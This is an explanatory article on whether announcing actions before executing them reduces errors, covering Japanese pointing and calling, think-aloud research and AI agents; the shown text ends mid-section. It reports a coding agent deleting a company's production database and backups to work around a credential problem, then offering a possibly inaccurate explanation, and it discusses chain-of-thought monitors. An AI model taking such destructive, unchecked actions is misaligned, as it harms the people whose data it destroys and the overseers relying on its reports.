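# Does having an agent announce intended actions before executing them reduce errors?

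## What counts as announcing an action, and how could it prevent errors?

An agent, whether a person or a machine, announces an action by stating what it is about to do. Railways, hospitals and software companies sometimes require announcements to prevent errors, which could work in two independent ways. Agents may make fewer errors when they have to say what they are about to do, and someone listening may catch an error before it takes effect.

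An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or using websites. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to tidy up a software project. The agent writes "I will delete the test database" and then issues a command that names the production database, the live one that holds the customers' records. The sentence is the announcement, and the command is a tool call, the machine-readable instruction through which an agent acts, so only the command affects the database.

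Having to write the announcement could have changed what the agent did next. A language model produces each word partly based on the words before it, so writing "test" in the announcement might have made "test" more likely in the command, or prompted the agent to check the name. The speaker effect is the change in the agent's own error rate caused by having to announce, whether or not anyone reads the announcement. In this case, the effect either did not occur or was too weak to prevent the error.

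The listener effect is the change in the chance that someone else catches an error before it takes effect. Here, an engineer who reads both the sentence and the command can see that two names clash, and can step in if the command has not already run. The sentence alone looks like a harmless proposal, so an engineer who reads nothing else lets it pass, perhaps with less concern than if the agent had written nothing.

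### Four kinds of statement

"Saying what you are doing" covers at least four things, and evidence about one of them does not automatically hold for the others.

| Kind of statement | Example | Whom it addresses | Does the agent wait for a reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status call | "Signal clear" | Often only the speaker, though colleagues may hear it | Usually not |
| Announcement of the next action | "I will delete the test database" | Someone who could object | Only if a rule or the software makes it wait |
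| Plan | "I will back up the data, remove the old tables and rebuild the index" | Whoever set the task | Often once, before the first step |
| Chain of thought | "The login fails, so perhaps the key has expired" | The model itself | No |

A status call reports what the speaker observes, not what they will do. Pointing and calling, the Japanese practice of pointing at an object and saying its name or state aloud before acting on it, consists largely of status calls. *The effects of "finger pointing and calling" on cognitive control processes* (Shinohara, Naito and colleagues, 2013) describes the typical form, in which the operator looks at a lamp or a button, points at it, calls its name or status, and only then operates it. When a driver calls "signal clear", a colleague can check the call against the signal but has to infer what the driver will do with the brake.

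An agent may announce its next action with or without an approval gate, a point at which it must wait for permission to act. Without a gate, a listener who objects has to intervene quickly, before the agent acts.

Plans usually come with a pause for approval, but the approval covers many actions at once, and the engineer may agree before the agent has decided the details that matter. For example, "Remove the old test data" may be a good step in a plan, but the agent can still name the wrong database when it carries out that step.

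A chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe it as working memory. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information flows upward through a fixed stack of layers and can return to earlier layers only through the text the model has already written. A long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through that text. Developers mostly reward the final result and do not grade the reasoning directly, so the text can contain things that training discourages in a message to a user, including an intent to misbehave. It can also leave out reasoning that mattered. Nor does it commit the agent to any action, so a model may consider deleting three databases and then delete none.

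Someone who reads an agent's chain of thought is overhearing reasoning that isn't addressed to them. Such a reader is usually called a monitor, which can be a person or, more often, a second AI model that reviews an agent's actions, its reasoning or both. AI companies, governments and outside organisations already use AI models as monitors, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour from what it is allowed to see, and access to the chain of thought tends to improve it.

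### Slips and mistakes

How a listener can use an announcement depends on whether the error is a slip or a mistake. A slip is an error in carrying out a correct intention, such as pressing the wrong button, while a mistake is an error in the intention itself. Reason (2008) gives medical examples of both in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. A physician who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 has made a slip, but one who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney problems has made a mistake and will write down the wrong dose as intended.

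People catch their slips more readily than their mistakes. According to *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981), detecting an error requires some mechanism that compares what one expected with what happened. A slip clashes with the right intention, which the person still has in mind, whereas someone who makes a mistake does what they meant to do and has no clash to notice until the results come in. A 1984 experiment by Allwood, summarised in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998), gives a rough measure of this difference. Sixteen people thought aloud while solving two statistics problems, and they detected 87% of their errors of execution and 52% of their errors in choosing a method.

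So an outsider can help most with mistakes. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, review studies in which operators who had misread a situation stuck to their interpretation until someone with a fresh view arrived. They also cite a finding that outsiders detect mistakes more easily than slips, and do better when they know the field and are present as the error happens. An announcement shows such a person the faulty intention before the agent acts on it. If the agent had written "I will delete the production database, since nobody seems to use it", the engineer could have objected after reading that sentence alone.

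With a slip the sentence is no help by itself. If the agent announces the right thing and then does the wrong one, the words are correct, and a listener who attends only to the words has no means of knowing that anything went wrong. The opening case, taken at face value, is of this kind. (Both terms assume an intention, which is an awkward thing to attribute to a language model. The sentence the agent writes can stand in for one. Whether it matches whatever produced the command is a further question.)

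Blavier and colleagues point out that when someone means to make coffee but makes tea, usually only that person can tell, because nobody else knows what they intended. If the person announces "coffee" first, an onlooker can also catch the mistake, but only by checking what the person actually does.

That comparison can be difficult. Norman argued that one can compare an intention with an act only at the same level of detail. In his example, a driver who intends to go home is, at one moment, moving one hand up and the other down to turn the steering wheel. Nobody could judge from the hands whether the movement suits the intention "drive home". The same difficulty arises with AI agents. If the announcement mentions the "test database" but the command contains an identifier made of letters and digits, the engineer has to look up the identifier to check whether they match.

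Some mistakes do not show in the wording of an announcement either. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software. To get round a problem with its login credentials, it deleted a storage volume that held the live data and the backups. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

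That explanation is weak evidence about what preceded the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* (2026) notes that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and a model can produce a fluent confession whether or not it is accurate. If the explanation is accurate, a sincere announcement would have read something like "I will delete the staging volume", and many reviewers would have approved it. The error was a mistaken belief about what the volume was connected to. Only an announcement that included the assumption ("this volume is used by staging alone, which I have not checked") would have revealed the error.

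Announcements help least with lapses, in which someone forgets to act, like the nurse in Reason's list who gives a dose late. An agent that forgets a step won't announce it, so a listener would have to notice that the announcement is missing. Lapses are common, making up about 41% of the 245 incidents Alexander classified from airline crews' reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database. About 39% were mistakes and 20% were slips. Slips that pilots corrected at once probably never reached the database, so the true share of slips is likely higher.

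The same incidents are a reason not to rely too heavily on the contrast between slips and mistakes. Air traffic controllers caught 60% of the slips and 56% of the mistakes, and Alexander found no significant difference between error types in who caught them. In one slip, a captain meant to set 8,000 feet but entered 3,000. Controllers may be good at catching slips like this because they gave the clearance and can watch the aircraft's altitude, so they can compare the two without any announcement from the cockpit.

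### A simple model

Let e0 be the share of actions that are wrong when the agent announces nothing, and d0 the share of those errors that somebody catches in time. The share of actions that do harm is then

e0(1 − d0).

With announcements both quantities may change, and the harm is

e1(1 − d1).

The speaker effect is the change from e0 to e1, and the listener effect is the change from d0 to d1. Announcing reduces harm when e1(1 − d1) is smaller than e0(1 − d0). The model treats every error as equally bad, which is clearly untrue for databases, but it still shows how the two effects interact.

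For a listener who relies on the words alone, d1 breaks down into three factors:

d1 = v × n × s

Here v is the share of errors that are visible in the words, n is the share of visible errors that the listener notices, and s is the share of noticed errors that there is still time to stop. Slips made after the announcement add nothing to v. If three quarters of an agent's errors were mistakes, and four fifths of those showed in the announcement, v would be 0.6. As for s, the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds by Crane's account, and Live Science relays Crane's complaint that the cloud provider's system asked for no confirmation. An announcement just before that command would have left a reader very little time. (The provider later said that it had restored the data.)

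The numbers in the following table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that announcing leaves the agent's own error rate at 2%, except where the table gives another figure, and that without announcements the listener catches a tenth of the errors by watching what the agent does.

| Situation | Error rate | Share caught | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 2% | 0.10 | 1.80% |
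| Listener reads the words (v = 0.6, n = 0.5, s = 0.9) | 2% | 0.27 | 1.46% |
| Listener has stopped reading (n = 0.05) | 2% | 0.027 | 1.95% |
| Listener has stopped reading, but the agent errs less | 1.5% | 0.027 | 1.46% |
| Listener reads the words and still watches the actions | 2% | 0.343 | 1.31% |

Over 10,000 actions, 180 errors get through when the agent acts without announcing, 146 when it announces to an attentive reader, and about 195 when the reader has stopped paying attention. The last figure is the highest because that reader stopped watching the actions to rely on the announcements, then began ignoring those too. To do as well as with no announcements, this reader has to notice about 19% of the errors visible in the announcements (0.10 divided by 0.6 × 0.9).

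If having to announce actions cut the agent's error rate from 2% to 1.5%, harm would fall to 1.46% even with almost nobody reading the announcements. An attentive reader would bring harm down to the same level if announcing did not change the agent's error rate. An experiment that records only the final harm therefore cannot separate the effect on the agent from the effect of the reader.

The last row of the table makes the generous assumption that reading and watching catch errors independently. Even so, it shows that the result depends heavily on whether the listener reads the announcements as well as watching the actions, or instead of watching them. A listener who keeps watching and barely reads still ends up at 1.75%, slightly better than with no announcements.

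An approval gate that held each action until the listener answered would raise s to 1. With the attentive reader's figures, this reduces harm only from 1.46% to 1.40%, because the listener usually had enough time already. Where an action takes effect within seconds, s starts near zero and a gate could account for most of the benefit.

The model also leaves out false alarms, which occur when the announcement is wrong but the action is right. Norman described a van driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window" instead, and kept saying it through several rounds of confusion. Similarly, if an agent wrote "production" while correctly addressing the test database, a careful listener would delay a correct action.

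## How much does pointing and calling reduce errors, and why?

Japan's labour ministry, the MHLW, tells employers that pointing and calling cuts mistakes to about a sixth, which other accounts report as a reduction of almost 85%. Both figures come from a laboratory task in which people pressed buttons. Most of the experiments test status calls, but in a few newer ones people called out the action they were going to take, which is much closer to an announcement.

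### What workers do, and since when

The MHLW teaches a fixed sequence in its guide for welfare facilities. The worker puts the left hand on the hip, looks at the object, stretches out the right arm, points with the index finger and names what needs checking. The worker then draws the hand back to the ear and considers whether the object is really in order, a step the guide marks with the character for "pause". If it is, the worker swings the hand down towards the object and says "yoshi!" ("good"). Where a loud voice would disturb residents, staff may silently touch the object instead.

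IEEE EMBS, an engineering society, gives two examples of calls that train drivers make. At a sign for a coming speed limit, the driver points and says "Limit 65 Distance 500", which reports a status. When leaving a station, the driver points at the timetable and says "Five o'clock 18 minutes 15 seconds depart Nagoya station". This second call is close to announcing an intended action, since the driver is about to depart, although the driver could also just be reading the timetable aloud.

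Pointing and calling began as an exchange between two people. Nishiue writes in *Pointing and Calling* that steam locomotive engineers and their assistants called out the names and states of signals to prevent misunderstandings. Railways put this "calling and response" into crew manuals from the 1910s. Crews added pointing from the late 1920s, and in 1970 Japanese National Railways first required employees to point when they called out signals. Factories and building sites also adopted the method. Researchers have mostly studied people working alone, with nobody else to catch an error, so their results concern the speaker effect.

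### The experiment behind the 85% figure

Research on human error in Japanese railways grew after a multiple collision at Mikawashima station in 1962, according to *列車運転士における展望的記憶エラー防止に関する研究*, Sato's 2023 doctoral thesis on memory errors in train drivers. Three years later, Kiyomiya and colleagues published the earliest known experiment on pointing and calling. *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes* reports that participants responded to five visual stimuli, which appeared one at a time in random order. Before responding, they pointed and called, only pointed, only called out the status of the stimulus, or did neither. They made significantly fewer errors when they pointed and called.

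*Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of “finger-pointing and call”* (Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto, 1996) modelled its first experiment on that design and also found fewer errors. The famous error rates, which the MHLW credits to the Railway Technical Research Institute and dates to 1994, appear to come from the same work.

| What people did before pressing a button | Wrong presses per 100 | Reduction |
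|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.38 | – |
| Called only | 1.00 | 58% |
| Pointed only | 0.75 | 68% |
| Pointed and called | 0.38 | 84% |

The calling-alone row is the most relevant to announcements, because a spoken or written announcement involves no gesture. Calling alone removed a little over half of the errors, which is a large effect but well short of the headline figure and slightly smaller than the effect of silent pointing. The match is still imperfect, because people in this design call out what they see, not what they are about to press.

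Pointing and calling seem to work in partly different ways. If each removed its own share of errors regardless of the other, using both would leave about 0.32 wrong presses per 100 (2.38 × 0.42 × 0.32), close to the observed 0.38. That inference needs precise rates, but the ministry's chart doesn't include the number of participants or presses. With 1,000 presses in each condition, for example, 0.38% would be about four errors, 0.75% about eight, and 2.38% about 24. Chance could easily produce the difference between four and eight errors, but it is a much less likely explanation for the difference between four and 24.

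In a second experiment, Haga and colleagues studied errors that occur when a misleading signal triggers a response, such as a driver speeding up at a green light even though a lower speed limit applies. Pointing and calling reduced these errors too, but Sato notes that the result does not show whether the pointing or the calling was responsible.

Two teams, some thirty years apart, found that the full pointing and calling procedure reduces errors when people choose between a few responses. How much it reduces them is less certain, and an error rate of 2.38% in a task like this is a poor guide to how often a driver misreads a signal.

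### Four explanations

In a short 2007 paper on pointing and eye movement, *指差しが眼球運動に及ぼす効果*, Haga listed four proposed reasons why pointing and calling works. Pointing may direct attention to the object. Using the eyes, mouth, ears and muscles together may make a check more reliable than looking alone. Speaking and moving may keep the worker alert. The procedure also adds a delay between seeing and acting, which may stop people from responding in haste. Haga wrote that, at the time, only the last of these explanations had any supporting data.

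To test how pointing affects attention, Haga recorded the eye movements of 20 students. A triangle or a square appeared for 0.75 seconds to the left or right of the centre of a screen, and then another shape appeared in the middle. The students clicked a mouse if the two shapes matched. Half of them pointed at every shape, half kept still, and nobody spoke. Those who pointed looked at the first shape on 95.7% of trials, compared with 75.2% for those who kept still, and they looked at it for longer (0.45 seconds compared with 0.37).

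Pointing clearly affected eye movements but did not improve accuracy, which was 97% with pointing and 98% without. Haga had expected no difference in accuracy, having chosen a task that people could do without looking closely. The last trial contained a surprise, a triangle with a small gap at one corner, and Haga predicted that students who pointed would notice it more often. Three of the ten who pointed noticed it, compared with two of the ten who didn't. Groups this small could reveal only a very large difference, so the result is little evidence for or against the prediction.

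Mitobe and Higuchi (2016), in *Does Finger Pointing Toward Drug Names Prevent Confusion Between Similar Names*, used a task with more room for error. Sixteen people looked at four drug names and decided as quickly and accurately as they could whether a target name was among them. Pointing made them look at each name longer and more often. It reduced errors only when the display contained a single name similar to the target, and the researchers suggest that pointing helps when errors are already fairly common. That would explain Haga's result, and it would also mean that pointing helps least in work that people already do almost perfectly.

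The idea that several senses add up fits the rates from 1994, since people did best when they both pointed and called. But it is hard to test in isolation, because every call adds a sound, a movement and a delay. The most useful evidence concerns memory. In *指差呼称が記憶成績に及ぼす効果* (2003), Takahashi and Haga showed 16 students instructions for four seconds each. Each instruction, such as "1A motor 1954", named a machine, its model number and a setting. The students either pointed at it and read it aloud or read it silently with their hands on their thighs. After a distraction of one or 30 seconds, they had to find the right machine among 16 and type in the setting.

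Pointing and reading aloud reduced errors overall, but only because students made fewer errors when typing the setting, which they had to recall without help. They were no better at picking the right machine from the display, where they only had to recognise it. This is disappointing for accident prevention, because carrying out the right operation on the wrong machine is the same kind of error as an agent deleting the wrong database. Some students' comments also suggested that pointing and calling got in the way of memorising.

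Speaking aloud may also help people recall a rule when they need it. Shinohara and colleagues tested this with 20 people who had to judge pairs of digits by one of three rules. A cue told them which rule applied, and on some trials they pointed at the cue and called it out. When the rule kept changing, they responded faster after calling and did not find the work more demanding. They were no more accurate, though. Overall, about 2.5% of some 8,000 responses were wrong. The procedure also changed how long people took to prepare, so a faster response to the digits does not mean the whole sequence took less time.

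This is the proposed mechanism most relevant to announcements, since people can hardly say what they are about to do without first retrieving it from memory. But the experiment is evidence only for a gain in speed.

The evidence on arousal is weak. An IEEE EMBS study measured blood flow in the brains of five people in a driving simulator. Frontal lobe activity rose more when they pointed and called than when they read a sign silently, only called or only pointed. In a second experiment, also with five people, imagining the procedure raised activity at the front of the brain by almost as much. The study reported no error rates for either experiment. Moving an arm and speaking would probably increase brain activity whether or not it prevents errors, so we can't learn much from these measurements.

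There is also some evidence against the idea that pointing and calling works mainly by keeping people alert. *Human error prevention effect of point and call check* (Shigemori, Sato and colleagues, 2013) describes five experiments on five proposed functions of the method, including guiding the gaze and strengthening memory. According to Sato, large gestures and loud calls made people worse at a vigilance task (watching for something that rarely happens) than not pointing or calling at all. If alertness were the main benefit, more vigorous gestures and calls should have helped.

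The remaining explanation is the delay. Haga says the reaction times from the 1996 experiments support it to some extent. Shinohara and colleagues also argue that the procedure slows people down and makes them control each step deliberately, which should help most with slips in habitual actions, such as locking the doors and windows before going out. By the same reasoning, it could do harm when people have to act at once.

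None of the four conditions in the classic experiments had people simply wait for as long as it takes to point and call, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of pointing and calling. If the delay accounts for most of the benefit, a button that did not respond for a second would work just as well, without anyone speaking. The ministry's version makes the two effects even harder to separate because it includes a deliberate pause while the hand is at the ear.

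How far the results apply beyond railways depends partly on which explanation is correct. A language model has no gaze to direct and does not get drowsy. Retrieving a rule and pausing before acting have at least rough counterparts in software, but the evidence for both is modest.

### Calling out the action itself

Sato's own experiments come closest to testing an announcement of intent. They deal with temporary speed limits, which railways impose because of engineering work or bad weather. A driver hears about the limit in advance and has to remember it at the right place, perhaps after years of driving the same stretch at full speed. Sato and two colleagues looked at 18 cases of speeding at one railway company between 2009 and 2016. Thirteen happened under a temporary limit, and in nine of those the driver had apparently known about the limit and forgotten it.

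These errors are lapses, which a listener can't easily catch because a driver who has forgotten the limit does not mention it. Sato thought speaking could help the driver instead, and designed a method of calling ahead, partly inspired by a British practice called commentary driving. Drivers can either repeat the instruction aloud from time to time until they have carried it out or, while the train is standing still, picture themselves carrying it out and describe this aloud.

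Two experiments with students tested whether saying an intention aloud helps people remember it. In one, some students said three times that they would press a certain key when certain words appeared, then spent 30 seconds imagining it. After an unrelated task, they remembered to press the key more often than students who had only heard the instruction. However, they had also spent more time on the instruction, so speaking may not have caused the improvement. In the other experiment, students kept repeating "when the computer task changes, press the slash key" until the task changed. They pressed the key in time more often than a silent group, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). An earlier study by Sato found the opposite, but its participants called out the intention only once, after an interruption, and had not been told the purpose of the call.

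The timing of calls may also matter. Sato had 120 students move a joystick in the direction of arrows on a screen and press buttons for digits, while ignoring arrows pointing in one particular direction. In one part of the experiment, the background turned pink on every twentieth trial and the students had to say, for example, "ignore up". They followed the forbidden arrow more often in that part, and their other responses were slower. Sato attributes this to the attention used up by watching for the pink background.

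In a follow-up with 122 students, one group called out whenever they liked and another imagined and described the task beforehand. Both groups followed the forbidden arrow less often than a group that did neither, and they did no worse on the rest of the task. The evidence is weak because chance would produce differences this large about one time in 20, and nobody recorded how often the students called.

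Sato concludes from these results that rules should not fix when drivers repeat their calls. This is a problem for requiring announcements, because such a rule normally fixes them just before the action. But the pink background appeared only with digits, never with an arrow, so the students were calling out an intention unrelated to their next move. The harm may have come from having to watch for a separate cue to speak. Sato did not test calls tied to the action itself, which would need no such cue.

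The last experiment tested 30 working drivers on a simulator of a line they knew. At one station, an experimenter playing the dispatcher told them about a 25 km/h speed limit between stations D and F because of rain. The researchers then made the train overrun the platform at D, switched a signal to stop as the train left E, and asked the driver to check a level crossing. Each time, the driver had to deal with the problem and remember the limit when setting off again.

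One of the 15 drivers who called ahead broke the limit, as did 4 of the 13 in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.15). Sato had removed two drivers from the comparison group because they called out the limit unprompted, as they did at work. All four speeding drivers in that group had forgotten the limit, while nobody who called ahead forgot it. The difference in forgetting is statistically significant (p = 0.03).

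The one driver who called ahead and still broke the limit had first repeated the dispatcher's instruction correctly. About 20 seconds later, the driver called "D to E" instead of "D to F", kept calling the wrong section, and sped up after E. Sato also gives a comparison that excludes this driver for not using the method correctly. In that comparison, 0 of 14 drivers who called ahead broke the limit, against 4 of 13 in the other group. The difference is significant (p = 0.04), but it overstates the method's benefit. A fair test has to count cases like this one, because people who have to announce their intentions will sometimes announce wrong ones and then act on them.

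Sato suspects that repeating the wrong section fixed it more firmly in the driver's memory. If so, calling ahead protected drivers against forgetting but made one driver's mistake worse. The driver said the wrong section aloud, so a colleague who had heard the dispatcher could have corrected it. Sato's remedy is to write the instruction down, which drivers normally do but did not do in the experiment.

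### From the laboratory to the workplace

Many workers who are supposed to point and call do not do it. Hamaguchi (2024), in *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について*, watched 70 tasks that required pointing and calling at a building site in Osaka, and saw it in none of them. All the workers Hamaguchi surveyed there and at sites in Fukushima knew the method, and about 70% had been trained in it. They said they skipped it because nobody around them did it, they were in a hurry or the job was short, and few blamed embarrassment.

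Hamaguchi then trained the workers, taught some of their managers to praise and scold them for it, and coached one group on site. About six weeks after the training, workers were pointing and calling in roughly 90% of the cases Hamaguchi observed, but two weeks after the experiment ended the figure was about 60%. The workers' answers to a questionnaire did not change significantly. So compliance can rise substantially while someone is paying attention to it, but some of the gain may soon fade.

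The use of pointing and calling also varies between departments of the same hospital. Kyoto University Hospital's *確認不足によるエラーに対するアンケート結果* (2016), a survey of its own departments, reports that most staff pointed and called in 26 nursing units and hardly anyone did in one. Among the clinical departments, most staff did so in 8 and hardly anyone did in 17.

People who point and call as instructed may still skip the step that matters, which is looking. In *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響*, a bachelor's thesis from Osaka, Kajita tested the method under time pressure. In the first experiment, people still made fewer errors when they pointed and called, but they remembered no more. Pointing may simply have made it easier to find things on the page. In the second, Kajita recorded separately whether people pointed, called and turned their faces properly towards the text. Late in the task, those under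 time pressure kept pointing and calling but began to skip looking properly at the text. They also found the procedure tiring and tedious.

According to IEEE EMBS, one advantage of pointing and calling is that a supervisor can easily verify from the gesture and call that a driver has seen the signal. Kajita's result suggests that the supervisor can verify only that the driver pointed and called.

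Sato expects something similar on the railways. Speeding is so rare that drivers almost never notice when a call has helped them, and if they call only because a rule demands it, the calls may become an empty routine and then stop. To persuade staff that the method works, Shigemori, Sato and Masuda (2012), in *Experience-based PC Learning System for Human Error Prevention by Point-and-Call Checks*, developed software that lets trainees try out each supposed benefit for themselves. Conductors and drivers rated their belief in the method higher after the training, but the ratings could not show whether they then made fewer errors. In Sato's student experiments, some people did no better when they called ahead, and some did worse.

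Shinohara and colleagues warn that having to point at and call a great many signals can itself cause fatigue and time pressure, and so lead to errors. A heavy workload can also interfere with other safety checks. In *注射業務遂行場面での多重課題が看護師の安全確認行為およびインシデントの発生に及ぼす影響*, Matsushita and Kobayashi report that 27 nurses doing simulated injection work performed only 20% to 70% of the necessary checks even in a calm setting, and fewer when several tasks competed for their attention.

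Direct evidence from real workplaces is scarce. Sudo and Kiyohara (2020) describe their study, *製造作業における「指差呼称」法と疲労度の関連*, as the first of the method on an actual production line. Thirty workers in a drug factory pointed and called as usual for ten working days, then three times as often for another ten. Their mental fatigue rose by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, and their eyes and arms were slightly more tired. No errors were recorded in either period.

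That last result was almost inevitable, because the factory normally records only about 17 accidents, incidents and near misses a year, or fewer than one every ten working days. Even if pointing and calling halved that number, showing the difference reliably would take about three years of records with the method and three without it. The study also compared more calling with less, and had no period without any. Its main finding is that extra calls have a small but measurable downside.

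Anecdotes can mislead about which effect was at work. Nishiue, a former train worker, recalls signalling a departure one minute early, soon after starting to work alone as a conductor, without having called out the departure time. Nishiue took this as a lesson in why the calls matter, and perhaps a call would have prevented the error, but the train stayed in the station because the driver noticed the mistake.

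The best-known example outside Asia is the New York subway. According to *Why Japan’s Rail Workers Can’t Stop Pointing at Things*, its conductors have pointed but not called since 1996, after Nathaniel Ford, then the chief transportation officer, came across the method on a business trip to Japan. Before opening the doors, a conductor must point at a striped board on the platform, which is opposite the conductor's window only when the whole train is alongside the platform. Doors had previously opened in the tunnel in a series of incidents.

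Nishiue credits the subway with "noticeable success in reducing errors" but gives no figures. Even a sharp fall in errors after 1996 would be hard to attribute to pointing, because the boards gave conductors a definite mark to look for, the rule forbade them to open the doors if they could not see it, and crews may have been more careful anyway after the incidents. The New York conductors also point in silence, so their results are not evidence on whether speaking helps.

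## Does thinking aloud make a person's work better or worse?

People who say whatever is on their minds while they work do about as well as people who work in silence, though they often take longer. People who also have to explain what they are doing tend to do better. Psychologists found this while testing the think-aloud, a research method in which people voice their thoughts as they work. If talking changes how people think, a recording is a poor guide to how they normally think, so researchers have compared talkers with silent workers many times. These comparisons concern the speaker effect, because the listener doesn't step in.

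### Three levels of report

The standard theory comes from *Verbal Reports as Data* by Ericsson and Simon (1980). They assume that whatever a person is attending to is held in short-term memory, which has room for only a few items. People can report only what is there or what they can still retrieve from long-term memory. How much reporting disturbs the work depends on what the person must do to put this information into words.

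| Level | What the speaker does | Example | Predicted effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voices thoughts that are already in words | "Carry the three", during mental arithmetic | None |
| 2 | Puts other thoughts, such as images, into words | Describing the shapes in a picture puzzle | Slower, but otherwise the same |
| 3 | Selects, infers or explains | Giving a reason for each move | A different way of working |

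Level 3 covers other kinds of speech besides giving reasons. It includes commentary driving, which partly inspired Sato's method of calling ahead, because drivers who have to report every hazard must keep judging whether what they see counts as one. It also includes describing one's own movements, if one doesn't normally pay attention to them. With enough practice, the steps of a task no longer pass through short-term memory, so an expert has to observe them before describing them.

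An announcement can therefore belong to any of the three levels. Someone who has just decided where to move a puzzle piece can say so with almost no extra effort, but a typist who had to name each key before pressing it would have to think about movements that normally need no thought.

### Talking without explaining

In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon review, Karpf (1973) showed 60 people pairs of letters that differed in features such as size, colour and border, and asked them to work out which feature marked the correct letter. Forty of them thought aloud on 15 problems while 20 worked in silence. The two groups solved about the same number, but those who thought aloud took roughly 50% longer. But a person doing mental multiplication was just as fast when voicing each step, as one would expect if the steps were already in words.

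Ericsson's own experiments with a sliding-tile puzzle fit the theory less well. On the first several puzzles, people who thought aloud made more moves than people who worked in silence, perhaps because they planned less. But the think-aloud group told an experimenter which tile to move, while the silent group typed their moves into a computer, so something other than thinking aloud may explain the difference.

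The broadest test is a meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, which combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The correlation between plain thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than people who worked in silence. Both kinds of talking tended to make tasks take longer. The near-zero correlation is what the theory predicts, but Ericsson helped to write that theory and is not a neutral judge of it. An average near zero could also mean that thinking aloud helps with some tasks and harms others.

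Companies that test websites and software also ask people to think aloud, which gives a rough idea of its effects outside psychology laboratories. MeasuringU's *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud* reports that thinking aloud makes such tests take about 20% longer, and that most studies found a negligible effect on whether people completed their tasks. Two studies found large effects in opposite directions. The completion rate was 24% higher among people who worked in silence in one study, and 23% higher among those who talked in the other.

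### Giving a reason for each move

The experiment most like announcing an action along with its reason is a study by Gagné and Smith (1962), which Ericsson and Simon describe in some detail. It used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Each extra disc doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so two discs take at least 3 moves, five take 31 and six take 63.

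People practised on towers of two to five discs and then tried one with six. During practice, some had to state a reason for each move and others did not. Gagné and Smith also told some people in each group to look for a general principle behind the puzzles.

People who gave reasons needed fewer moves during practice, and they solved the six-disc tower in far fewer moves and much less time. Telling people to look for a principle made no difference there. Gagné and Smith suggested that having to give reasons had forced people to think.

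As with pointing and calling, the benefit could have come from the delay. The experimenters had the impression that people took longer over each move when they had to justify it, but they did not time the moves. Wilder and Harvey (1971) ran a similar experiment and recorded the time. One group gave reasons aloud, another was firmly told to state their reasons silently to themselves, and a third did neither. The first two groups used fewer moves than the third, with no difference between them, and all three took about the same time overall.

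This suggests that forming the reason produces the benefit, and it is good evidence that neither extra time nor the sound of one's own voice does. Requiring people to speak may still be useful because nobody can check whether they have formed a reason silently. In a third experiment, Davis and colleagues (1968) asked people once, at the start, to give reasons. The instruction had no effect during practice, although the people who received it used fewer moves on the final tower. Ericsson and Simon suspect that people stopped following the instruction because the puzzle was demanding and nobody was enforcing it.

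Davis and colleagues also varied whether an experimenter was in the room. During practice, people did better with the experimenter present, whether or not they had to give reasons. A workplace that introduces announcements along with someone to listen to them could easily credit the announcements with an improvement that came from the listener's presence.

All these experiments count moves, and a person can make fewer moves without making fewer errors of thought, because they may try out the bad moves in their head instead of on the pegs. This ambiguity is awkward for a psychologist. But where actions have consequences, catching bad moves before they are made is most of what one would want from an announcement, since a wrong move that someone only imagines does no damage.

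Ray (1957) found something similar without asking for reasons. People solved a problem by setting switches, and those who first had to tell the experimenter what they were going to do needed fewer attempts. This is about as close as the think-aloud literature gets to testing a pure announcement, and it is a reason to doubt that naming an action is always neutral. Ray did not report how long people took. In a later switch-setting experiment by Duncan (1963), people instructed to think also needed fewer attempts, but they took longer to reach the solution. Announcing may have helped in Ray's experiment because it made people plan, which other prompts can also do.

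Having to explain one's reasoning does not always help. In a study by Brehmer (1974), people who had to describe the rule behind each prediction predicted no better than others. Bower and King (1967) made people state a hypothesis before classifying each item, which helped only on the first problem. In an unpublished study by Baranowski, psychologists who had to explain their clinical judgements took two to three times as long and seem to have weighed the evidence differently. They were highly skilled and probably made such judgements largely by recognition, so having to explain them replaced their usual method with a slower one. Nothing in the result suggests that the slower method was better.

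### When talking does harm

The best-known evidence that talking can hurt performance comes from Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*. They studied insight problems, in which people typically get stuck on an obvious approach and then suddenly see the answer. One example is making a triangle of ten coins point the other way by moving only three coins.

In one experiment, 123 students worked on six such problems. After two minutes on each, some had to stop and write down how they had been trying to solve it, some did a crossword for the same length of time, and some carried on without a break. Those who wrote about their approach solved 37% of the problems, compared with 48% for the crossword group and 51% for the uninterrupted group. The writers did worse even though they had an extra minute and a half to think about each problem.

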